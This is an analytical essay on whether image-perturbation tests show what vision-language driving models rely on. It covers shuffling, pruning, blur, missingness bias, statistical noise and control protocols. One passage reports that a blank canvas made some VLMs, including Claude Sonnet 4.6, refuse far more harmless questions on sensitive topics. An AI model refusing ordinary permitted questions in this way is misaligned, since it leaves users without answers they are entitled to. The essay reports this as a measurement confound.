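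Suppose the token in place *i* of the sequence has content *xᵢ* and position index *pᵢ*. With rotary encoding, its attention score for token *j* depends on *xᵢ*, *xⱼ* and the offset *pᵢ* − *pⱼ*. Under two-way attention, where every token can draw on every other, the result depends only on which content has which index.

Global shuffling with a permutation *π* gives the content *x*_π(i) the index *pᵢ*. Positional shuffling with the inverse permutation produces the same pairs of content and index. Because a random permutation is as likely as its inverse, the two operators have the same effect on average.

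With causal masking, a token attends only to earlier ones, so in a model that numbers its tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on, the offset *pᵢ* − *pⱼ* is never negative. Global and positional shuffling both put contents in the wrong places. Global shuffling keeps the indices in order, but positional shuffling also produces negative offsets, which never occur in training. For example, if the indices 0, 1, 2 become 2, 0, 1, the second token attends to the first at an offset of −2. In a random permutation, half of all pairs have negative offsets on average.

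The unfamiliar offsets arise only when image tokens attend to one another. The question comes after the image and keeps its higher indices, so the offsets between text and image stay positive and within the usual range.

The driving model is based on Qwen2.5-VL, which gives each visual token separate indices for time, height and width. In a single image, the time index is the same for every token. The tokens run row by row from the top, so in training a token never attends to one in a lower row, and the height offset is never negative. The width offset can be positive or negative even in normal use, because a token can attend to tokens on either side of it in the rows above. Positional shuffling therefore creates unfamiliar offsets mainly in height.

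Width would hardly matter anyway, because Qwen2.5-VL assigns it to the slowest-turning parts of the rotary encoding. Cui, Yang and colleagues calculate that in an image 36 tokens wide, mirroring the width indices changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians, or about a third of a degree. As they point out, this makes their null result for Qwen2.5-VL in the table above weak evidence. The result for InternVL3 is more informative, because its language model numbers the tokens in a single sequence and the same edit changes the angles by 0.32 radians on average.

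Their other experiments suggest roughly how large the effect of unfamiliar offsets might be. Mirroring only the height indices in the language model makes every height offset between different rows negative. This changed 5.2% of the up–down answers in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the size the driving model uses, and 11.6% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Some of these changes may come from the reversed layout rather than the unfamiliar offsets. In InternVL3-2B, mirroring the indices within each row also produces negative offsets but changed only 2.5% of the left–right answers. That model may be unusually robust to such offsets because its training varied the spacing between indices.

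The mechanism is therefore plausible, but these results suggest its effect is modest. They come from orderly reversals and questions about photographs, whereas He and colleagues scrambled the indices at random while the model was driving. A direct test would apply positional shuffling and then use two-way attention among the image tokens only, to remove their causal order. A model trained with causal attention would first have to adapt.

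## What happened when all three levels were tested on one driving model?

The drop under positional shuffling is one of 15 results that He and colleagues obtained from a single driving model, Impromptu-VLA. In their closed-loop test, the model drove worse with heavily blurred images than with no images at all. Lost information cannot explain this result, because a blurred image shows more of the scene than no image. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

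### The model and the two tests

Chi and colleagues made Impromptu-VLA by training Qwen2.5-VL in two stages, first on clips of difficult conditions from eight public driving datasets, then on nuScenes. The difficult conditions included roadworks, animals on the road and unclear road edges. For their tests, He and colleagues used the public 3-billion-parameter version without further training. They damaged only the front-view image, or the visual tokens made from it, and left the text prompt unchanged.

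The open-loop score is the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths after one, two and three seconds. He and colleagues say they used the "NavTest" split of nuScenes, although that name normally belongs to another driving benchmark, NAVSIM. Their clean error of 0.311 m is close to the 0.30 m that Chi and colleagues published for nuScenes, so the data are probably the usual nuScenes data.

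The closed-loop test used *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), which turns recorded nuScenes drives into dangerous situations. A neural renderer learns the scene from the recording and can draw what the cameras would see from a slightly different position. The simulator removes the moving road users and puts one vehicle on a collision course. This vehicle stands in the car's lane, drives towards the car or crosses from the side. If the car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. The other vehicle's position, angle and speed vary at random from run to run. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times, whereas He and colleagues ran each 30 times per condition.

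Under the NeuroNCAP formula given earlier, a run without a collision earns 5 points, and a run with one earns between 0 and 4, depending on how much the car reduced the impact speed. The original rules do not treat leaving the road as a failure, so He and colleagues gave such runs a zero.

The human driver in the recording never encountered the inserted vehicle, so the recorded motion contains no reaction to it. The image is the model's only source of information about the vehicle.

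| Perturbation | Path error, open loop | NeuroNCAP score, closed loop | Runs with a collision | Runs that left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% | 1.5% |
| Gaussian replacement | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.471 (−5.4%) | 73.7% | 5.4% |
| Image removal | 0.333 m (+7.1%) | 1.328 (−14.6%) | 79.3% | 0.9% |
| Downsampling, 50% | 0.316 m (+1.6%) | 1.473 (−5.3%) | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Downsampling, 75% | 0.318 m (+2.3%) | 1.132 (−27.2%) | 83.9% | 1.9% |
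| Downsampling, 90% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.066 (−31.5%) | 85.0% | 1.7% |
| Random pruning, 50% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.362 (−12.4%) | 81.0% | 0.7% |
| Random pruning, 75% | 0.319 m (+2.6%) | 1.397 (−10.2%) | 78.5% | 1.9% |
| Random pruning, 90% | 0.322 m (+3.5%) | 1.396 (−10.2%) | 78.8% | 1.4% |
| FastV pruning, 50% | 0.318 m (+2.3%) | 1.284 (−17.4%) | 79.0% | 3.5% |
| FastV pruning, 75% | 0.323 m (+3.9%) | 1.478 (−5.0%) | 77.9% | 1.0% |
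| FastV pruning, 90% | 0.329 m (+5.8%) | 1.456 (−6.4%) | 75.5% | 0.7% |
| Global shuffling | 0.318 m (+2.2%) | 1.446 (−7.0%) | 78.0% | 1.2% |
| Positional shuffling | 0.317 m (+1.9%) | 1.310 (−15.8%) | 81.4% | 0.7% |
| Block-4 shuffling | 0.322 m (+3.5%) | 1.538 (−1.1%) | 76.4% | 1.7% |
| Block-8 shuffling | 0.325 m (+4.5%) | 1.680 (+8.0%) | 73.1% | 1.7% |

He and colleagues conclude that the model depends on vision unevenly. The open-loop error never rose by more than 7.1%, so in their view predicting a recorded path relies mainly on the motion history. In closed loop, heavy downsampling reduced performance far more than token pruning did. They infer that the encoder needs a good image to form meaningful tokens, but planning then needs only a few of them. They take the larger loss under positional shuffling as a sign that spatial indexing matters. They suggest that the gain from shuffling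 in blocks of eight may reflect more cautious driving, because a fragmented scene could make the surroundings seem more complex.

They add that the results come from one model and that tests on others would be needed to generalize them.

### Two centimetres in open loop

Removing the image raised Impromptu-VLA's average error relative to the human driver's path by only 0.022 m, to 0.333 m. This was still slightly lower than the 0.34 m error of a version with images that Chi and colleagues had trained on nuScenes alone. The result fits the earlier findings with camera-free planners. Because the ego state reveals so much about the driver's path, *VLGA* (2026), which presents another driving VLA, focuses on nuScenes results obtained without that input.

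The open-loop error changed only slightly, but it never fell as downsampling, random pruning or FastV became more severe, and it was largest when the image was removed altogether. This is consistent with the model getting a little useful information from the image and gradually losing it.

The closed-loop changes are larger and much less orderly. FastV pruning by 90% gave the second-largest open-loop error but lowered the closed-loop score by only 6.4%, while downsampling by 90% barely affected the open-loop error and gave the worst closed-loop score. Across the 15 perturbations, the correlation between path error and NeuroNCAP score is about +0.3, so perturbations with a larger path error had, if anything, slightly better NeuroNCAP scores. With only 15 points, this correlation could easily be chance, but the open-loop results clearly did not predict the closed-loop ones.

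### How much could be chance?

He and colleagues give no error bars, but their averages allow a rough estimate, given the number of runs and the typical variation between runs.

He and colleagues do not say how many scenarios they used. Ljungbergh and colleagues list 20 scenarios in their supplement: ten with a stationary vehicle, five frontal and five from the side. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, also count 20. The one scenario that He and colleagues illustrate, "stationary-106", is on the supplement's list. If they used all 20, each condition has 600 runs.

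A reasonable estimate for the standard deviation of a single run's score is 2, based on the clean condition. There, 76.6% of runs ended in a collision and 1.5% ended off the road. If no run counts as both, the remaining 21.9% scored 5 points each, which contributes 1.095 to the average of 1.555. The other 0.46 points are partial credit for collisions at reduced speed. The standard deviation would be about 1.8 if every collision received the same partial credit, and about 2.2 if a few received nearly 4 points and the rest received none.

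The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then

√(2²/600 + 2²/600) ≈ 0.115 points

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same formula for comparing two language models without pairing their answers. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.23 points, or about 15% of the clean score.

Only downsampling by 75% and 90% clearly exceeds the threshold, with losses of 3.7 and 4.2 standard errors. FastV pruning by 50%, positional shuffling and image removal lie right around it, between 2.0 and 2.4. The other ten perturbations fall short. With 15 comparisons, we should expect roughly one false alarm. A standard correction for this raises the threshold to about 2.9 standard errors, which only the two heavy downsampling conditions exceed.

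The scores of the other 13 perturbations vary only slightly more than they would by chance. Their standard deviation is 0.106 points, compared with the roughly 0.08 that random variation alone would produce if all 13 had the same true effect.

This weakens several of the conclusions above. Positional shuffling scored 0.136 points below global shuffling, which is only 1.2 standard errors, so there may be no real difference for spatial indexing or unfamiliar position offsets to explain. With FastV, discarding half the tokens lowered the score by 17.4%, while discarding three quarters lowered it by only 5.0%. That order is strange, but the gap is 1.7 standard errors, so chance is a likely explanation.

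The gain from block-8 shuffling is 1.1 standard errors. The averages also don't suggest that the model drove more cautiously. A more cautious driver should have slower collisions, which earn more partial credit, but the average collision earned about 0.57 points under block-8 shuffling and 0.60 in the clean condition.

#### The independence assumption

The estimate treats all 600 runs as independent, but runs of the same scenario resemble one another. The 15% figure is too strict for comparing two conditions on only these 20 scenarios, because fixed differences between scenarios do not add to the error. If the aim is to describe how the model behaves in dangerous situations in general, the sample is the 20 scenarios, not the 600 runs, and the error may be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such groups more than triples the standard error on some language-model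 tests. The 20 scenarios also come from only 14 recorded drives, because some drives are used for more than one type of collision.

Ljungbergh and colleagues give each of the three scenario types equal weight in the average, so one frontal scenario counts as much as two stationary ones. If He and colleagues did the same, the threshold rises only from 14.6% to 15.3%.

A paired comparison could detect smaller effects. NeuroNCAP uses fixed random seeds, so a given run of a scenario can start from the same situation with and without the perturbation. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 10%. The paired comparison needs scores from individual runs, but He and colleagues report only averages.

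*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) compares two variants of a driving model on the same 150 simulated scenes. The average score rose from 0.534 to 0.590 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with scores paired by scene, the interval for the improvement included zero, running from −0.013 to +0.125.

Pairing also works less well if the same seed can lead to different runs. In *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), two runs of the same command in the CARLA driving simulator ended with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. NeuroNCAP stops at the first collision, which avoids this problem.

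More runs would also help, at least for the narrower question about these 20 scenarios. With the original 100 runs per scenario, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect would be about 8%. Detecting a difference of 5% would take roughly 250 runs per scenario.

### How much does the model gain from its camera?

Impromptu-VLA avoided a collision in 23.4% of its runs with the image and 20.7% without it. Its NeuroNCAP score, on a scale from 0 to 5, was 0.227 points higher with the image.

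Impromptu-VLA's score of 1.328 without an image is surprisingly high. Ljungbergh and colleagues measured 0.73 for UniAD and 0.66 for VAD, two planners that use cameras all around the car, when nothing corrected their planned paths afterwards. The setups may differ in other ways, but the stricter rule for leaving the road can only have lowered Impromptu-VLA's score. A model without vision can score points because a crash is certain only if the car keeps its speed and steering. If the model slows the car for any reason, or steers along a path suggested by its recent motion, the car may miss the other vehicle or hit it more gently.

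A model that used its camera well could do much better. Ljungbergh and colleagues also tested a simple rule that kept the car at constant speed and braked whenever UniAD's object detector detected an object less than two seconds ahead. This rule scored 2.65 overall and 4.72 in the stationary scenarios.

The image does affect Impromptu-VLA's driving in some situations. In the "stationary-106" run that He and colleagues illustrate, the model slowed down for the parked vehicle when it had the full image and drove on when it had none. It also slowed down after global shuffling and, to a lesser extent, after 75% random pruning. This is a single run, and it does not include downsampling, the perturbation with the largest effect.

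Removing the image lowers the average score by only 14.6%, so the test has little room to distinguish between kinds of visual information. A perturbation that only took away useful information could lower the score by at most that much. Any larger drop means that the damaged image made the driving worse than having no image.

### Why would a blurred image be worse than none?

Downsampling the image by 90% lowered the model's score more than twice as much as removing the image. The difference is 0.262 points, or 2.3 standard errors, which is only suggestive on its own. The comparison with Gaussian replacement is clearer. The model scored 0.405 points higher with random noise than with the heavily downsampled image, a difference of 3.5 standard errors, even though the noise contains no information about the scene.

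Lost information does not fully explain the results, because noise and image removal should then have been the two worst conditions. Unfamiliar input does not fully explain them either, because noise resembles the training images even less than a blurred street does.

One possibility is that a blurred street still looks like a street, but the other vehicle is hard to make out. The model might then plan as it would for an empty road. With noise or no image, it may fall back on its recent motion or on some average way of driving, which happens to be safer in these scenarios. He and colleagues did not test this. One could test it by comparing the speeds the model plans under blur, under noise, and on a sharp image of the same road without the inserted vehicle.

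With Gaussian replacement, the share of runs with a collision fell from 76.6% to 73.7%, but the share that left the road rose from 1.5% to 5.4%, or from about 9 runs to 32. A car that has left the road can no longer hit a vehicle in its lane. Assuming no run did both, 78.1% of runs ended in one of these failures with clean images and 79.1% with noise.

The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the added rule. Under the original scoring, a run that leaves the road without hitting anything can earn 5 points. If every run that left the road had earned 5 points, the score would have been 1.74 with noise and 1.63 with clean images, and noise would have appeared to improve the driving.

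Noise also differs from a missing image in how often the car left the road. Without an image, only 0.9% of runs did. The noise evidently influenced the steering, so He and colleagues go too far when they attribute the smaller loss under noise to the "mere presence of the visual channel". The scores under noise and removal also differ by only 1.2 standard errors.

### Unequal doses

The comparison between downsampling and pruning supports the main conclusion about planning, that it needs only a small set of high-level features. But the same percentage means different amounts of damage under the two methods. He et al. write that downsampling scales both dimensions of the image by a fixed ratio. If 90% is the reduction in each dimension, a vehicle 80 pixels wide shrinks to 8 pixels, and only 1% of the image's pixels remain, whereas pruning 90% of the tokens leaves 10% of them.

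Arranged by how much is left, the closed-loop results look different:

| Share of pixels or tokens left | Downsampling | Random pruning | FastV pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | −12.4% | −17.4% |
| 25% | −5.3% | −10.2% | −5.0% |
| 10% | – | −10.2% | −6.4% |
| 6.25% | −27.2% | – | – |
| 1% | −31.5% | – | – |

With 25% of the pixels or tokens kept, the only share tested with all three operators, downsampling lowered the score no more than pruning did. The large losses from downsampling appear at 6.25% and 1%, below any share tested with pruning. The closest remaining comparison is between 6.25% of the pixels and 10% of the tokens, where downsampling scored 0.26 points lower than random pruning and 0.32 lower than FastV, or 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. Damage before the encoder may well be worse, but this comparison cannot separate the stage of the damage from its amount. Reducing each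 side by 68% would leave 10% of the pixels and allow a direct comparison with the heaviest pruning.

Even equal shares of tokens and pixels would not necessarily hold equal information. Earlier pruning experiments showed that each surviving token can retain some information about its discarded neighbours. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, so 1% of the pixels can hold much more than 1% of the picture's useful information.

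Repetition also favours random pruning. He and colleagues apply each perturbation afresh at every time step, and a step lasts half a second, so a car on course for a crash after four seconds has about eight chances to react. With 90% pruning, a token in a given position has a 10% chance of surviving any one step but a 57% chance of surviving at least one of eight. Downsampling removes the same fine detail at every step. If the model detects the other vehicle only once and starts to brake, the car's lower speed becomes part of the motion history in the next prompt, so a single detection can affect later steps.

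For the same reason, the closed-loop results also include the effects of earlier perturbations, although He and colleagues intend to measure only the immediate effect of each one. They damage each image independently, but the car's position, speed and next view depend on how the model responded to earlier damaged images.

### A baseline below the published score

The clean score of 1.555 is much lower than expected. Chi and colleagues published a score of 2.15 for the same 3-billion-parameter model, with collisions in 65.5% of runs. *AutoVLA-D* (2026) repeats the 2.15, while *ColaVLA* (2025) lists a score of 2.06 and collisions in 65.1% of runs. The papers differ more on individual scenario types than on the averages. For stationary vehicles, the original paper reports 1.77 and *ColaVLA* reports 2.55.

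The stricter rule for leaving the road explains little of the gap. It affected 1.5% of the clean runs, and each could have lost at most 5 points, so the rule lowered the average by no more than 0.075. Without it, the score would have been at most 1.63. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since even the distance to 2.06 is more than four standard errors if both evaluations used 600 runs. Differences in image resolution, text-generation settings or the version of the simulation code could be responsible, but He and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

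The gap to the lower published figure is 0.505 points, slightly more than the 0.489 points lost under the most damaging perturbation, which removed 99% of the pixels. The gap comes from an unidentified difference between two laboratories' setups.

It could also change how much the model appears to depend on vision. If something in the setup already made the images less useful, the perturbations could do less further damage. If the clean score were 2.06 and the score without an image stayed at 1.328, removing the image would lower the score by 36% instead of 14.6%. This is only an illustration, because the score without an image might also have changed. Settling the question would require reproducing the published score before applying any perturbation.

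## When does a fall in score measure reliance on what was disrupted?

A fall in score on altered images shows that a model relies on the disrupted property in ordinary images only if the experimenter can rule out other causes. Heavy blur, for example, made Impromptu-VLA drive worse than no image at all, which missing information cannot explain. The altered image may be unlike anything in the training data (*off-distribution*), or it may add misleading signals. The edit may change more than the intended property, or be much stronger than the edit it is compared with. The output may also vary from run to run, and the score may reward an action that requires no image.

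A score can fall because the model lost information or because it received a misleading signal, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect *deletion* and the second *spoofing*. Li and Janson studied GPT-2-small, a text-only language model, by replacing the output of one internal component with a value that contains no information about the input. Common choices are zero, the component's average output, and its output for some other random input. All three delete the same information, so if one lowers performance more than another, the difference comes from spoofing.

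Li and Janson therefore searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. For the median component, the loss with this constant was 33.0% of the loss with the average output, 17.7% of the loss with another of its outputs chosen at random, and 11.1% of the loss with zeros. So nearly nine tenths of the component's apparent importance under zeros was an artefact of the replacement.

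The same argument applies to whole images. Replacing an image with grey, black or noise, or omitting it, removes the entire scene. Unless one of these changes happens to help the model, the smallest fall in score among them is an upper limit on the fall caused by missing information. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which masks parts of the scene in tests of robot models, averages over several masking strategies instead. The average depends less on any one strategy, but it still includes the spoofing from all of them.

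### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-pixel squares from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, a few at a time. For ResNet-50, they painted the squares black. With half of the squares black, the model's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. These errors are understandable, because a picture full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this skew *missingness bias*.

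ResNet-50's answers changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, its new answers were only weakly related to the original ones on a measure of conceptual similarity. A network that had only lost information should make closer mistakes, such as naming the wrong breed of dog.

A convolutional network needs an unbroken grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill every hole, but a vision transformer can process any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues turned the photograph into tokens with positional encodings for ViT-S, a small transformer, then deleted the tokens of the missing squares before the first attention layer. This leaves no black squares or artificial edges and, unlike pruning after the encoder, removes the content completely. ViT-S's predictions remained spread roughly evenly across classes, and it usually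 gave its original answer or a related one, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

Part of this advantage came from the network rather than the method. When Jain and colleagues painted the squares black for ViT-S too, the bias was much smaller than in ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further. Convolutional networks do not always have a strong bias, since black 16-pixel squares hardly affected ConvNeXt in later tests by Malik and colleagues.

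A shortened list of tokens could be unfamiliar to a transformer. To check this, Jain and colleagues retrained both networks on images with half of the patches removed. The retrained ResNet-50 changed far fewer of its predictions than the original when patches were removed, while ViT-S behaved much as before. Unfamiliarity therefore explains many of ResNet-50's changed predictions and few of ViT-S's. But retraining is a poor way to correct a reliance test, because the retrained network may rely on different things from the original.

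Changing the fill does not solve the problem. The average colour, a random colour and random pixel values all gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but leaked information, because the content of a fully blurred photograph is often still recognizable.

The bias also affects methods that explain a classifier's answer. LIME switches regions of an image on and off and ranks them by their effect on the answer. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, the top regions agreed between colours hardly more than random selections would. Removing the top regions changed ResNet-50's answers no faster than removing random ones, but it was clearly faster for ViT-S with dropped tokens.

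Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that transformers can have the problem too. Their classifier for brain scans switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Like Jain and colleagues, they compare how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ *p′*(*c*) ln(*p′*(*c*) ÷ *p*(*c*))

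where *p*(*c*) is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class *c*, *p′*(*c*) is the share of masked ones, and the sum runs over all classes. If a model calls half of the intact scans healthy, but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19. A model that answers "healthy" because a patch hides the tumour would also raise this number. Hidden tumours do not explain the whole skew, though, because it persisted when Sridhar and colleagues spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

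Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its class scores. They fit the correction so that masked images get the same answers as intact ones, preferably with a separate fit for each fraction of the image masked. MCal often matched or beat retraining, so they consider the bias superficial. It is less suited to a reliance test, because the correction is fitted to reproduce the answer to the intact image even when masking has removed evidence the model relied on. But the correction can only shift and mix the class scores, so it cannot restore evidence they no longer contain.

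A blank image can change whether a VLM answers at all. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models harmless questions on sensitive topics such as privacy, with and without a blank white canvas. The canvas raised the refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12% to 63% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 12% to 46%, but left Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly unchanged. The rate also varied with the canvas's colour and size. In Qwen3-VL-8B, padding the text to the same number of tokens did not raise refusals, so input length was not the cause. Some of the fall in a benchmark score after a blank substitution may therefore come from refusals.

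### Side effects and unequal strengths

An edit often changes more than its name suggests. Shuffling patches creates new edges, for example, and omitting an image changes the format of the prompt. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) controls for the format change by substituting a grey image of the same size. An edit can also make the answer key wrong. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, point out that a common "elastic" distortion moves objects but not the boxes that serve as the answer key, so a detector can lose points for finding an object in its new place.

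Becker and colleagues also measured how strong the usual severity levels are, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. At level 3, a saturation change scores 0.083 and Gaussian noise scores 0.513. Elastic distortion is milder at level 3 (0.207) than at level 1 (0.424).

Matching perturbations by measured distortion instead of severity level only partly helps, because the measures disagree. By 1 − SSIM, which is based on local brightness, contrast and structure, the mildest fog (0.163) distorts images much more than the strongest Gaussian noise (0.067), but by LPIPS the noise distorts them three times as much as the fog. So if a model loses more accuracy to noise than to fog at "the same" severity, this does not show which property it relies on more.

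*DISTRACT* (Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, 2026) studies trackers, models that follow an object through a video, here guided by a written description. It treats severity levels as comparable only within one type of damage. It uses the same noise pattern at every severity and for every description, so that differences between random patterns don't affect the comparisons.

Their experiments on the trackers' internal states show why an edit needs a control. After giving a tracker a misleading description, they replaced one of its internal states with the state produced by the correct description, and the tracker moved back towards its target. But states from unrelated descriptions were not significantly less effective, so the benefit may have come from removing the misleading state rather than from adding the correct one.

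Masking random regions is a similar control for images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares it with masking the regions that contributed most to a classifier's task performance. Masking those regions lowered performance more than random masking in all but one combination of model and dataset. With a 56 × 56 grid, however, random masking sometimes lowered it more, which suggests that the model was reacting to the masks themselves.

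Another check is to repeat the test with a second replacement. *To See or To Please* (2026) tests nine VLMs with both blank and noise images and concludes that its results are not artefacts of the blank ones, but the evidence is mixed. The models' shortcut rates with blank and noise images had a correlation of only 0.37, while another of its measures had a correlation of 0.896.

A reliance measure is also more credible if it predicts errors on unedited images. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measured reliance in 18 VLMs by editing images, and found that it correlated with hallucination on unedited images at 0.75, or 0.89 after correcting for each model's bias towards certain answers. These correlations are for reliance averaged over many objects, and the link is weaker for individual objects.

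### Does a controller use its camera?

De Curtò and colleagues combined many of these controls in their study of VLMs as controllers. In the main experiment, a model sees a simulated road from above and selects left, right, straight, slow or stop. They took 144 frames from four traffic scenarios and sent each frame to five hosted models with the same prompt under eight conditions:

| Image | What the condition tests |
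|---|---|
| Real frame | Reference |
| Same frame again | How much the answer varies anyway |
| Uniform grey | Whether the model reads the image at all |
| Random pixels | Whether it uses any content |
| Another frame from the same scenario | Whether it uses this particular frame |
| Frame from another scenario | Whether it uses the scene context |
| None | Whether the prompt alone is enough |
| Frame reflected across the lanes | Whether left and right swap |

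#### Repeated images

Their simplest measure of dependence is the share of frames on which the action changes when grey replaces the real frame. For Kimi-K3 this was 0.771, which looks like heavy use of the image. But when Kimi-K3 received the same frame twice, its action changed on 0.792 of the frames. De Curtò and colleagues subtract this noise floor:

adjusted dependence = 0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021

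Kimi-K3 repeated its action only 21% of the time, about the 20% expected from choosing randomly among five actions. Hosted models can vary like this even at temperature 0, which should make them always pick the most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues saw the same in their models, so they collected all the answers for a comparison in a single job.

De Curtò and colleagues classify Kimi-K3 as random with respect to the image, which may be slightly too strong. With so much noise, the agreement has little room to fall further, so a weak effect could fail to show in the adjusted figure. A standard test also found that the frequencies of the five actions differed between conditions (*p* < 0.0001), a difference that random variation alone would rarely produce. Kimi-K3 may react to the kind of image it gets, but far too unreliably to steer anything. In a run thirty minutes earlier, the adjusted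 dependence was +0.160.

MiniCPM-V-4.5 had the opposite problem. It never contradicted itself, and its adjusted dependence was 1.000, the highest possible value. It chose "stop" for every grey image and "slow" for 142 of the 144 real frames. Across the real frames, its choice of action had no significant relation to the distance of the vehicle ahead. The grey-image test therefore showed only that MiniCPM-V-4.5 can tell a road from a blank picture. Substituting frames from another scenario revealed this limit, because it left 98.6% of the model's actions unchanged.

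For SmolVLM, a small model run locally, the conclusion about reliance on the image depends on whether the image is replaced with grey or removed. The model kept the same action on 90.3% of frames when the image was grey, but on only 9.7% when there was no image.

#### Refusals and default actions

One model gave no usable action on 54 of the 144 grey images, compared with one of the 144 real frames. The association between image type and output, measured by Cramér's *V* (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), was 0.46, but it was zero among the usable actions. The grey images changed whether the model gave a usable action but had no detectable effect on which one it chose.

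A default action can also hide a loss. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "stop" every time the image was grey, random or absent. These actions still matched those for the real frames in 39.6% of cases, because it had also chosen "stop" for 57 of the 144 real frames. It did use the real images, as the median distance to the vehicle ahead was 5.0 m when it chose "stop", 26.8 m for "slow" and 33.2 m for "left".

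Closed-loop scores can reward a default action even more, which is how the constant "slow" policy beat the scripted controller. In a later experiment, four of six VLMs crashed in only one of 12 runs, although none of the six judged the geometry reliably. One of the four, Qwen3.5-9B, had chosen "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions. In such a simulator, a perturbation that makes a model choose "slow" more often could raise its score.

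#### Reflection

A reflected frame is a more natural input than a grey one and allows a precise prediction, but the flip has to match the scene. De Curtò and colleagues use a horizontal road seen from above, so they flip the picture top to bottom, which swaps the lanes but keeps the direction of travel.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose "left" on 50 frames. On their reflections it chose "slow" 25 times, "left" 24 times, "stop" once and "right" never. It apparently used "left" to mean the road was clear. The distance test could not have revealed this, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B passed it. Kimi-K3 swapped directions in 22.5% of 40 cases, close to the 20% expected from random choice. MiniCPM-V-4.5 never chose a direction, so the reflection test cannot assess it.

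#### The positive control and the prompt

Models might also fail because the images show too little. To rule this out, de Curtò and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that used only the pixels. It estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead with an average error of 9 cm over 274 frames and swapped left and right correctly in all ten cases where the test applied. The images therefore contained enough information. However, they designed the program for this simulator's graphics, so its success does not show that the information survives a VLM's encoder. The program also crashed in two of 12 runs, more often than the VLMs that mostly slowed down. This is further evidence that the crash rate is a poor test of vision.

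The results also depend on the prompt. Adding worked examples to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's prompt raised its most common action from 37% to 96% of the answers. Its dependence on the image, measured with the grey replacement, rose from 0.63 to 1.00, which would indicate complete dependence, even though the model now chose the same action on almost every real frame.

### A worked protocol

Suppose we downsample a driving model's input images to test whether it relies on fine visual detail to brake for a stationary vehicle. The numbers below are invented.

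1. Start with a task that needs the property. Take 40 simulated road scenarios and render each one with and without a vehicle in the car's lane. The starting speed and motion history are the same in both. A pair counts as correct only if the car slows down for the vehicle and keeps its speed on the empty road. This excludes success through a default action, because a model that always slows down scores zero.

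*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test VLMs. In one pair, the question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. That point is at (−1, −1) in one picture and at (6, −1) in the other, so a model that ignores the picture cannot get both right. For ordinary benchmarks, the paper measures the share of accuracy that remains without the image and corrects it for guessing. Before the correction, the shares for BLINK and MathVerse are similar, at 0.83 and 0.85. After it, they are 0.27 and 0.66.

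2. Run a positive control. An ordinary object detector should find the vehicle in the intact images, and its results on the downsampled ones show roughly how much usable detail remains at each strength. This excludes the possibility that the original pictures were inadequate. Replacing every image with grey should also bring the pair score close to zero. If it doesn't, the model is getting the answer from another input.

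3. Repeat the unaltered runs with new random seeds. If 8% of the pairs change from correct to incorrect or back without any change to the image, a perturbation that changes 10% of them has shown very little. This step prevents the experimenter from mistaking the model's own variability for an effect.

4. Vary the strength. Reduce each side of the image by 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. At 0%, the image passes through the same software unchanged, so any effect there is a programming error. A vehicle 80 pixels wide shrinks to 40, 20 and 8 pixels, so the model should fail earlier for small vehicles than for large ones. If it fails at the same strength for both, or while the detector still finds the vehicle easily, the blur may be disturbing it in some other way. Using several strengths excludes a conclusion that depends on one arbitrary setting. It does not make downsampling comparable with noise or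 pruning.

5. Add an artefact control. In one version, downsample only the area around the vehicle. In another, downsample an equally large area of the background. Treat the same areas the same way in the matching empty scene. Both versions contain an odd blurred patch, but only one removes detail from the vehicle, so the difference between their scores is the estimate of reliance. This largely excludes unfamiliar input, misleading signals and side effects, provided that the two patches are about equally strange to the model. Placing the background patch on the road surface, near the vehicle, makes that more plausible.

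6. Pair the runs and calculate an interval. Start every version of a scenario from the same seed, subtract the scores within each scenario, and treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. De Curtò and colleagues do this with driving episodes, and Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar with videos. It prevents many similar runs from passing as independent evidence.

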